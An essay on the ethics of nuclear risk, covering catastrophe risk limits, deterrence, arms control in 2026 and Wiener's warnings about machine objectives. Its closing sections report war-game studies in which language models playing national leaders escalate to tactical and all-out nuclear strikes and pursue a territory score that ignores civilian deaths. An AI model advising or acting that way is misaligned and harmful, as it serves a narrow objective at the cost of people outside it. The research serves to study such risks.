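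There are good reasons to doubt the story. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, found no basis for deriving a probability in the 1946 report. When he asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Bethe also thought that Buck, who had no scientific training, had misunderstood Compton. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent nevertheless infers that Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected it. Compton's silence is weak evidence, because he died three years after the article appeared. It is safest to treat the threshold as a figure a magazine attributed to him, not a rule the project applied.

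The American government decided what was safe within a secret programme, and no neutral government had a chance to question it. The 1946 report remained classified until 1973. The German leadership had at least heard of the danger. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that he had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and that Hitler was not pleased that the earth under his rule might become a glowing star.

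Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, claimed to count everyone's welfare, as Russell did, but he saw no reason to give anyone else a say. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, repeats Compton's recollection of asking Groves whether he put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves answered that the welfare of man must come first, but challenged Compton to name an agency that could do more for mankind than the United States.

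Since ignition was impossible, the objective risk was zero, and on the objective ex ante view nobody had a complaint. But the scientists had to decide without being certain that their physics was complete. Nine years later, the designers of the bomb tested at Bikini expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute little to the explosion. The scientists were right to check the ignition calculation before the 1945 test. It would have been better if people who were not building the bomb had checked it too, though wartime secrecy made that hard. The usual reason for haste had also weakened, because Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test.

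### How small a risk would have to be

By the time Kent wrote, physicists were debating the safety of a particle collider at the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The fear was that collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would turn all the matter it touched into more of the same until it had converted the whole Earth. The theoretical arguments against this were strong, but two groups of physicists also looked for evidence that relied less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or large numbers of stars, and the physicists used this to calculate an upper limit on the risk.

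One group's main result put the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten years at less than 2 in 100 million, which the group called a safe and stringent bound. Kent multiplied this bound by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. The other group's most cautious assumptions gave a bound of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. These figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. But Kent argued that a bound is reassuring on its own only if people would go ahead even if they knew the risk was that high. He doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

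He then worked out what limit would match existing safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk until the chance of an accident, which would typically kill about five people, was below one in a million per year. That is 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world's population of 6 billion gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year for an accident that would kill everyone.

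This limit ignores future generations. Kent saw no good reason to care less about unknown people in the future than about unknown people alive today, and the British rules also required at least equal protection for later people. He assumed a population of 10¹⁰, lifespans of 100 years and another billion years of human life on earth, so destroying the planet would mean the loss of 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁷ lives. That is about 10⁷ times the number of people now alive, so counting them lowers the limit by the same factor, to 10⁻²² a year. Kent called the calculation crude and the further tightening controversial.

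| Risk or limit | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through nuclear war (Ord's guess, spread over a century) | 10⁻⁵ |
| Human extinction through an asteroid | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |
| Kent's limit, present lives only | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Kent's limit, with future lives | 10⁻²² |

Some people involved in collider policy preferred an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not excuse an avoidable one. Almost everyone now alive will die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that this hardly changed the total number of deaths.

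He partly accepted another objection, that his limits leave out the benefits of research. A discovery might someday save many lives, and the chance of that could easily exceed 10⁻¹⁵. But a laboratory that uses this argument has to claim that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible.

Ord's guess at the risk from nuclear war is ten billion times Kent's less demanding limit. No government could show that a disarmed world would meet the limit either, so exceeding it doesn't prove that disarmament is right. The limits suit a collider because its owners can leave it switched off at little risk to anyone. A nuclear-armed state has no comparably safe option, so it has to compare the risks of its policies. The limits are still a strong reason not to add to the danger for purposes unrelated to safety, such as building more warheads for prestige.

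Kent also wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a risky experiment, with advice from experts who had no stake in it. He thought policy should follow the majority's view, and that the case for the stricter limit depended on whether people thought killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. The surveys by Schubert and colleagues suggest that most people do not think so, so a majority might support the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ but not 10⁻²². However, a vote among people now alive excludes the future people whom the stricter limit is meant to protect.

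## What a wider moral scope requires of states

A government that counts everyone's welfare still has to deal with rivals that may not. It controls its own weapons but not theirs, and the harm to the rest of the world depends on both arsenals. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when a wider moral scope leads to restraint.

### A game between two states

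Suppose two states each choose whether to arm, with invented payoffs. If neither arms, each gets 3. If both arm, each gets 1, because they have paid for the weapons and live in more danger. If only one arms, it gets 4, because it can threaten the other, which gets 0. Outsiders, meaning everyone else, including people not yet born, lose nothing if neither state arms, 3 if one does and 6 if both do.

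| Outcome | First state | Second state | Outsiders | Total | Total if one-sided arming costs outsiders 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the first arms | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| Only the second arms | 0 | 4 | −3 | 1 | −6 |
| Both arm | 1 | 1 | −6 | −4 | −4 |

A state that counts only its own welfare will arm. Arming gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if its rival shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival arms. The rival reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1, although both could have had 3 by showing restraint. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

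A state that counts everyone compares the totals. If its rival restrains, restraint produces 6 and arming produces 1. If its rival arms, restraint produces 1 and arming produces −4. The state therefore restrains whatever its rival does, even though this may leave it with 0. It would do the same if it gave people outside its borders less weight than its own, as long as that weight was above one-sixth. Even a state that gave its rival no weight would restrain if it gave everyone else full weight.

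Now suppose that one-sided arming reduces outsiders' welfare by 10 instead of 3. A state with no armed rival might conquer its neighbours, for example, or frightened countries might rush to build weapons. The impartial state still chooses restraint if its rival does. But against an armed rival, restraint now produces −6 and arming produces −4, so the impartial state arms too.

Two governments with the same moral scope can disagree about unilateral disarmament because they expect it to have different effects. For example, McMahan hoped the Soviet Union would respond to American disarmament by dismantling weapons, while Nye fears that such a step would embolden aggressors.

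Moral scope still matters in the second version of the game. An impartial state that is unsure what its rival will do should restrain itself unless it thinks the rival is more than 6 in 7 likely to arm. A state that counts only its own people's welfare arms even when it is certain that its rival won't. Two impartial states also aren't tempted to cheat on an agreement, but each needs to know that the other is keeping it, so inspections would be very valuable to them.

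Real governments have more than two options, since they also decide how many weapons to keep, where to aim them and how quickly they could launch them.

### Conditions for keeping the weapons

The Catholic bishops of the United States addressed these choices in *The Challenge of Peace*, a 1983 pastoral letter. In a line that Nye quotes, they called their contemporaries "the first generation since Genesis with the power to virtually destroy God's Creation". They condemned deliberate attacks on cities, even in retaliation, and could see no situation that would justify starting a nuclear war. Yet they gave deterrence what they called a strictly conditioned moral acceptance. A government could keep nuclear weapons only to prevent others from using theirs, which ruled out plans to fight and win a long nuclear war. It could keep enough weapons to deter but could not seek superiority. It also had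 to treat deterrence as a step towards disarmament and judge each new weapon by whether it made disarmament more likely.

Under the last condition, the bishops' acceptance would lapse if governments stopped moving towards disarmament. In 2017 Pope Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons as well as the threat to use them, and a Catholic who thinks governments have stopped can reach the same conclusion from the bishops' premises. The letter was less clear about the threat itself. If a government may never destroy a city, it can deter an enemy only if the enemy doubts that it will keep to this rule or fears attacks on its own military targets, and the bishops had doubts about those attacks too.

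Nye also accepts deterrence only under certain conditions. He states them as five maxims, drawn from the just war tradition of weighing motives, means and consequences.

1. Self-defence is a just cause, but a limited one.
2. Never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons.
3. Minimise harm to innocent people.
4. Reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term.
5. Try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

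The first maxim rules out ideological crusades but allows a state to defend its allies. Under the second, the United States should answer a Russian nuclear strike in Ukraine by devastating Russian forces there with conventional weapons. On the third, Nye thinks governments protect innocent people mainly by making war less likely, since many military targets are close to cities. The fourth counts against launching missiles on warning of an attack and against letting battlefield commanders decide to use nuclear weapons. To follow the fifth, he would protect South Korea and Japan by stationing American troops there instead of nuclear weapons, because troops would share the danger and reassure the allies that America would not abandon them.

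He would like the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but thinks it should have done so when tensions were lower. The decision to make that promise now would have to depend on its effect on allies, who might build their own nuclear weapons if they felt less protected.

Nye also discusses the theologian Paul Ramsey, who compared deterrence to tying babies to car bumpers to make people drive carefully. Nye answers that citizens today do not suffer from nuclear anxiety as the babies would. This misses much of what is wrong with tying babies to bumpers. Even a baby who slept through the journey would have been put in danger to control somebody else's driving. Deterrence likewise endangers a Peruvian teacher who never thinks about nuclear weapons in order to control what other countries' governments do.

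### Rohlfing's reply

In *The Myth of "Just" Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), Joan Rohlfing praises the five maxims but argues that deterrence cannot satisfy any of them. Self-defence is hardly just if it could bring down societies that took no part in the war. To make its threat credible, a state must plan attacks, train crews and rehearse launches, which means treating nuclear weapons much like other weapons. Fire and fallout would kill innocent people however accurate the missiles were. Governments reject measures that would reduce the risk of nuclear war and reliance on nuclear weapons, such as deep cuts to arsenals or taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, because they think these would weaken the deterrent.

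She adds that deterrence addresses only deliberate attacks. A nuclear war could also begin with a false warning, a technical failure or a cyberattack. Keeping thousands of weapons ready to fire, as deterrence is supposed to require, makes all three more dangerous.

Rohlfing goes too far when she says that serious cuts are difficult, if not impossible, while states rely on deterrence. By Nye's figures, the world had some 50,000 warheads at the Cold War peak and about 13,000 when he wrote, and the nuclear powers relied on deterrence throughout. Her point about self-defence is harder to answer unless deterrence protects outsiders more than it endangers them.

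Rohlfing wants a security system whose failure could not end civilisation or set it back by years, decades or centuries. She accepts that conflict and some risk will remain. She proposes strict control of nuclear technology and a legal ban on possessing, using or deploying nuclear weapons. She thinks this system would take a generation or more to build. Inspectors can already monitor civil nuclear fuel and detect test explosions, and she expects a lack of political will to be a bigger obstacle than technology.

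Rohlfing's standard is easier to use than Jonas's rule against any gamble with humanity, because it specifies what a government should look for in a design. But a disarmed world could also fail, if a crisis set off a race to rebuild the weapons. To meet her standard, she would have to show that this failure could not destroy civilisation either.

### About 200 warheads each

Rendall thought states without nuclear weapons should never build them, even if this exposed them to blackmail or conquest. People living five hundred years from now, he wrote, will not much care who ran a country in the twenty-first century, but they may care very much if they have to live in radioactive ruins. Ideally the nuclear powers would disarm for the same reason, but he stopped short of recommending this because they cannot reliably bind themselves not to rearm in a crisis. He feared a race to rearm, in which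 weapons built in a hurry would be badly controlled and whichever state was ahead might attack before the other caught up.

In 2007 Rendall proposed minimum deterrence, with around 200 warheads each for the United States and Russia. He argued that people who trust deterrence should expect it to work at least as well as before, because no sane government would accept retaliation on that scale. If it failed, the damage would be smaller. Rendall thought people who believe major war is inevitable should support the cuts even if they brought war sooner, because the generation that had relied on the weapons would suffer more of the harm.

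He also considered ways to spare outsiders without cutting arsenals. States could promise to aim only at military targets, but they can retarget a missile within seconds, so nobody could verify the promise. Neutron bombs, which kill mainly by radiation, might in theory kill people in Moscow without destroying its buildings or harming people in distant countries such as Brazil. But the bombs could still start large fires, and people could shelter from the radiation in cellars.

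If the United States and Russia between them fired 400 warheads of 100 kilotons at cities, and these cities burned like the Indian and Pakistani ones in Xia and colleagues' simulations, about a third of humanity would have nothing to eat. In the simulated war between the United States and Russia, which used 4,400 warheads, the share was four-fifths. Cutting each country's arsenal to 200 warheads would therefore make extinction or permanent collapse much less likely, but people in countries outside the war, such as Peru, might still starve.

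Minimum deterrence also conflicts with the bishops' rule against attacking cities. A state with few warheads cannot destroy a large enemy force, so it usually threatens the population instead. Rendall sets this objection aside by assuming, for the sake of argument, that enemy civilians are legitimate targets. He notes that the philosopher David Lewis thought a state could aim a modest arsenal at the enemy's weapons without making war more likely. If Lewis was right, a government could follow both Rendall and the bishops. Otherwise, it has to choose between keeping a possible war smaller and not threatening cities.

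The proposal has also become harder to carry out since 2007. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, so cutting to 200 each would leave the United States and Russia well behind China unless it made cuts too.

### The treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons

The United Nations officially aims to abolish nuclear weapons. allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026) quotes its Secretary-General, António Guterres, calling their total elimination "the only guarantee they will never be used again". The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted on 7 July 2017 and in force since 22 January 2021, makes abolition a legal duty for the states that join it. The treaty bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays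 out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* explains.

The preamble to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons justifies the ban on the grounds that the risks of these weapons concern the security of all humanity. It says their effects cross national borders and have grave implications for human survival and the health of current and future generations. A preamble creates no duties by itself, but the treaty's articles make no exception for a state whose survival is at stake, a case the International Court of Justice left open in 1996. The articles also require parties to help victims of nuclear weapons and clean up contaminated land.

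Even so, a state can still put its own interests first under the treaty. A party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised the supreme interests of its country, but it must give twelve months' notice. If it is fighting a war when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the war ends. A government therefore has to decide to withdraw well before a crisis.

By late 2026 the treaty had 75 parties. One of them is Peru, which ratified it in 2021, so it is hard to argue that Peru's government has accepted the risk on behalf of its people. But no nuclear-armed state has joined, so the treaty binds none of them. All nine boycotted its first review conference, which closed in New York on 4 December, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The parties agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by the more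 than 2,000 nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

The United States, Britain and France announced on the day the nuclear ban treaty was adopted that they would never join. They said it ignored current security conditions and did nothing to address North Korea's weapons. They also said it was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with more than seventy years of peace in Europe and North Asia. In 2018 China and Russia joined them in stating that the ban could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters of the ban reply that the two treaties complement each other.

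The deterrence argument assumes that deterrence is acceptable, which is what the treaty was written to deny. The appeal to seventy years of peace is a real argument, but it mentions only the regions that American weapons protect, not others that share the danger. The most serious difficulty is North Korea, which could ignore the ban while others obeyed it. Outsiders might then face the large loss from one-sided arming in the second version of the game.

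### Arms control at the end of 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) says the treaty had limited each side to 1,550 warheads and 700 delivery systems and provided for inspections. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the president of the UN General Assembly said that, for the first time since 1972, there were no binding limits on strategic arsenals.

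Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) recounts that Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's main limits while Russia and the United States worked out a new agreement, and that Donald Trump declined. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted a new kind of arms control that would include China. China has resisted because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. A three-way treaty might protect outsiders better than a two-way one, but the United States let the old limits lapse before any negotiations on new ones had begun.

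On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association points out that the United States, Russia and China, with Britain and France, went further in 2022 by also naming a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal. These five states have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. The Association wants them to freeze the size of their forces while they negotiate.

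At the summit, Xi called for nuclear weapons to be prohibited and destroyed (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). Eleven days later, his government boycotted the conference on the treaty that prohibits them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains in force, but its members can no longer agree on how well it is working. Their review conference ended on 22 May 2026 without a final document. They last adopted one in 2010, according to *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. Negotiators had already removed a call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*,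 still found divisions over disarmament, proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

### Whether self-interest would be enough

Self-interest can produce more restraint than it does in the first game, because states meet repeatedly. Suppose two selfish states agree to restrain themselves, and each will arm permanently if the other cheats. A state that cheats gets 4 instead of 3 once, then 1 instead of 3 in every later round. If the chance of a further round is always above one in three, a state can expect to lose by cheating. Nye observes that the Cold War rivals slowly developed rules for avoiding nuclear war out of self-interest, without warm relations or trust.

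But the two states need not consider outsiders' losses in that bargain. Suppose each state got 4 instead of 1 when both armed, because nuclear weapons kept the peace between them. Neither would then want an agreement, although the total, including outsiders' losses, would be only 2, compared with 6 if both restrained. This is close to what optimists about deterrence believe. If they are right that nuclear weapons make the states that own them safer, self-interest gives those states less reason to give them up, and people elsewhere must rely on those states to count their welfare too.

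Rendall thinks that national interest, properly understood, would nearly always rule out nuclear deterrence. A nation includes its future generations, and a policy that protects the next few from conquest while making a later nuclear war almost certain is bad for the nation as a whole. He allows a possible exception for a country whose enemies mean to exterminate it. This argument depends on his view that the risk of war will keep accumulating. Governments would also have to look centuries ahead, and voters who will not look that far ahead for foreigners may not do so for their own distant descendants either.

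The failures of 2026 do not prove that narrow moral scope is the obstacle. The three leaders in Shenzhen agreed that none of them could win a nuclear war, so limits on their arsenals may well be in their own countries' interests too. The obstacle may instead be that they distrust one another or have misjudged what is good for their own people. Wider concern would not remove the distrust, but it would give each government a reason to accept some disadvantage in a treaty for the sake of people in other countries. For example, an American president who counted the welfare of Peruvians might keep New START's limits for another year even if China gained slightly from the delay.

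### Slowing the development of AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same problem of restraint between rivals. In July 2026 a group of leading technologists warned in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that they "could be close to automating AI research", which might speed up development "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, 2026). If they are right, a mistake by one company or country could harm people everywhere, most of whom have no say in how quickly that company or country works.

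President Trump refused to slow down, vowing never to "stifle" AI and saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September. Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. His administration had given a fuller reason in its July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, which argued that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages. In November, however, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails on AI were good, according to The Korea Times.

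The original game fits AI poorly if the technologists are right, because a country that raced alone might lose control of its own systems. Suppose racing alone (arming alone in the original game) gets a state 2 instead of 4. A state that counts only its own welfare will then race only if it expects its rival to race. The two sides in this dispute may therefore disagree less about whose welfare counts than about how dangerous the technology is and what China would do.

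A government that counted everyone's welfare would consider the danger to people outside the race, but also the benefits that a slowdown might delay. If faster AI research produced a malaria vaccine five years earlier, most of the children it saved would be African. The government would have to weigh those children's lives against the chance of a disaster, and might slow the riskiest work while letting medical research continue. A separate weakness in the administration's case for racing is its assumption that the winner will control what it has built, which the technologists doubt.

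## What a military machine is told to count

A government that kept its military machines under complete control could still use them to endanger everyone else. An automated system ranks its options by how well they serve its *objective*, the quantity or goal that people build or instruct it to pursue. If the objective includes nothing about the people of Peru, the system won't rank a plan lower for starving them. A human officer with equally narrow orders might hesitate when he saw how many Peruvians would die. Whoever writes a machine's objective therefore decides whose welfare affects its choices, perhaps without noticing.

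### Wiener's war game

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) started from programs that played checkers. The simplest ones gave fixed numerical weights to things like captured pieces and mobility, and played the move with the highest total. A newer kind also reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit its wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

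Wiener thought that learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They could not learn this from real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be wiped out before there were enough wars to learn from, and the weapons would change too much between wars. The machines would have to learn from war games, as officers do. A game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and if that rule differs from "what we actually wish for our country", the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including the nation's survival.

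A machine that plays a war game for victory will ignore its own side's survival unless the definition of victory includes it. Without malfunctioning, a machine that learned well would find a winning plan that ruins its own side, which one that learned badly might miss. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) compares this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish on a magic talisman for £200 without specifying that their son should live, and receive the money as compensation for his death at work.

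A designer could include the country's survival in the rules and still train the machine on games in which the country survives too easily. Wiener pointed out that nobody had ever fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so people could only guess at the hunger and disease that would follow. Those who guessed the least damage could present themselves as patriots, and generals and missile companies had reasons to agree with them.

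### Speed, safety devices and blame

People could watch the machine and stop it if it went wrong, but Wiener doubted that they would be quick enough. He compared them to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An off switch likewise doesn't help people who don't yet know they need it. Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. When people have less time to correct a machine, what they told it to count beforehand matters more.

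Wiener also thought that fail-safe devices gave less protection than people assumed. An engineer who knows that pumps can burst can design one that empties itself when it fails. But engineers cannot design a safeguard against a danger that nobody has recognised, and Wiener feared that a remote danger to the whole human race might go unrecognised until it arrived. For example, scientists began to use the term "nuclear winter" almost twenty years after he wrote, so no engineer in 1964 could have built a safeguard against it or included it in a machine's objective.

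Some officials might want the machine because it would spare them the decision. Wiener mentioned shipwrecked sailors who draw lots to decide whom to eat, and firing squads in which some rifles hold blanks. He expected the official who pushed the button in the next atomic war to ease his conscience in the same way. But people would still be responsible for what the machine advised. If its advice led to a famine in Peru, the people who had left Peruvians out of its objective would have made that decision years earlier, and the leaders who relied on the machine would have accepted it.

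### Two ways an objective can fail

In 1960 Wiener asked what "we" wish for "our country". The failure he described was an objective that misstates the nation's interest. A machine could avoid that failure and serve national survival perfectly, yet its objective would still be too narrow if it ignored everyone else.

Suppose a machine has to choose between three plans in a war. The numbers are invented.

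| Plan | Territory points | Own citizens killed | Foreigners killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-out nuclear war | 10 | 100 million | 3 billion |
| Surprise nuclear strike | 6 | 1 million | 901 million |
| Conventional war | 1 | 2 million | 1 million |

A machine that maximises territory chooses all-out nuclear war, which is Wiener's "victory on points". The government is horrified and tells the machine to minimise the deaths of its own citizens instead. The machine now chooses the surprise strike, which kills a million fewer citizens than the conventional war but 900 million more foreigners, most of them by famine. If the objective gave each foreigner more than 1/900 of a citizen's weight, the machine would choose the conventional war.

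The government would probably discover the first mistake in testing, because the simulation would end with its own country in ruins. A machine with the second mistake could pass every test that checks only whether it serves the nation, and engineers cannot correct the mistake until somebody decides that foreigners' welfare counts.

Most defenders of national partiality would reject the surprise strike too, since they would not let a government poison a marsh across the border to save its own people. A human official might share that limit even if no one had written it down. Wiener observed that a mechanical servant will never give its master even "a questioning glance", so people who want their machines to stay within that limit have to write it into them.

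A narrow objective does not always harm outsiders, since a machine that counted only American deaths would still avoid a strike that ruined America's own climate. Outsiders are in most danger when their interests and the nation's diverge, as they do in the table.

### Whether a wider objective is possible

A designer can add foreign deaths to a machine's objective in one line, but the machine then needs a forecast of those deaths, which depends on how much soot burning cities would send into the stratosphere. Using the Los Alamos estimate makes the predicted famine much smaller and removes most of the reason to spare third parties, even though the objective still counts their deaths in full.

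Future generations are harder to include, and an objective that covers them can be as badly stated as a narrow one. A machine that gave future lives full weight would be open to fanaticism, because tiny changes in the chance of extinction could decide everything it did. A fast machine might simply act on a result that an official would perhaps have recognised as wrong. Telling a machine only to minimise the chance of extinction is risky too, because it might recommend a surprise attack to destroy a rival's arsenal if its forecasts were confident enough.

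Designers could also forbid certain acts, such as attacks on cities, regardless of the machine's calculations. This protects people without anyone assigning a value to their lives, but only from acts the designers thought of.

Wiener suggested keeping a human expert in the process. Nobody could reduce good translation to formal rules, so he wanted the machine to offer several versions of each sentence and a translator to choose between them. He thought the same arrangement would suit medical diagnosis. It suits nuclear war less well because, as he wrote, atomic warfare has no experts. The person in the process also has his own view of whose welfare counts. Someone who agreed with the Americans who preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to a peace deal would not correct a machine that left Iranians out of its count.

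The government that owns the machine would set its objective, probably in secret, just as the Manhattan Project judged in secret whether the first atomic test was safe. Even if the objective counted Peruvians fully, they would have had no say in it. A treaty could give them a say by requiring, for example, that military planning systems give some weight to deaths in countries outside a war. Inspectors would struggle to enforce it, because a state could change the software as easily as it can retarget a missile. A legislature could more easily require its own armed forces to disclose what their systems count, though its members answer only to their own country's citizens.

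### Language models in nuclear crises

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not fit Wiener's picture exactly, because nobody writes a formula for what they should value. Developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing and then adjust them, partly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Such a model's answers may take into account people its instructions never mention, or leave out people its users assumed would be included.

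Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so for now AI models matter mainly as sources of advice. Kenneth Payne, a defence scholar at King's College London, said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," but that models are already used to advise human strategists. Advice that omits famine in third countries could still influence a president's decision.

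In an early experiment in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had several models play invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few arms races ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One fictional state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through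 sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

The scoring closely matched what Wiener had feared. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but neither side lost points for dead civilians. Other countries appeared only as allies or onlookers who might lose respect for a leader who backed down. A state could win by launching an all-out nuclear attack, unless its opponent launched one on the same turn.

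The table gives the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the first of these levels in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate how often anyone fired a weapon, because some of the higher options were threats. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, but Payne says every game contained some nuclear signalling. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly.

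All-out war happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. GPT-5.2 reached it the other two times by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with an action up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one case and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. In open-ended games against other models it was usually restrained, and it lost all four. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in all eight. Near the end of one, it wrote that it was "losing on the only victory metric (territory)" and chose the campaign of tactical strikes. It limited those strikes to military targets and said it was avoiding population centres, although this would not improve its score. In another game, Gemini declared that "we either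 win together or perish together" and threatened to launch everything at the enemy's population centres.

GPT-5.2 therefore showed some concern for people who were not counted in the score, though not enough to keep it from using nuclear weapons. Payne suspects that this restraint came from its training with human raters, but he cannot prove it because OpenAI has not published the details.

### What the simulations can show

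Payne's scenarios gave the models strong reasons to escalate. In the one where Gemini chose all-out war, Payne told both sides that whoever hesitated would face annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". The games with deadlines also had different stories from the open-ended games, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions the design of the accidents, which could only make a crisis worse. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, mistakenly treats these random accidents as choices by the models. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings.

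The study is therefore weak evidence about what a model would advise if a president asked how to keep people safe. It is better evidence for Wiener's argument, because the score left out most of what makes nuclear war terrible, and the models often chose actions that would raise it.

Other researchers have seen more restraint. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put models in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. The researchers expected escalation because of earlier studies, but at first the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations without going to war.

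Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, cast different real countries as the decision-maker and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. These rates are not directly comparable with Payne's, because each scenario was a single question with no opponent and no score. But they suggest that the high rates of nuclear use in his games resulted in large part from the rules.

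Some of the answers were also close to arbitrary, since all five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A president who asked the same question twice might get different advice. Three of the models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt included sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Seven of the eight models chose them most often when advising North Korea. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do rather than recommending what it should do. Jensen and colleagues say their design cannot show whether such differences are strategically appropriate. The five options name actions but not their victims, so the answers do not show how much weight a model gives to people in other countries.

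### How models weigh lives by country

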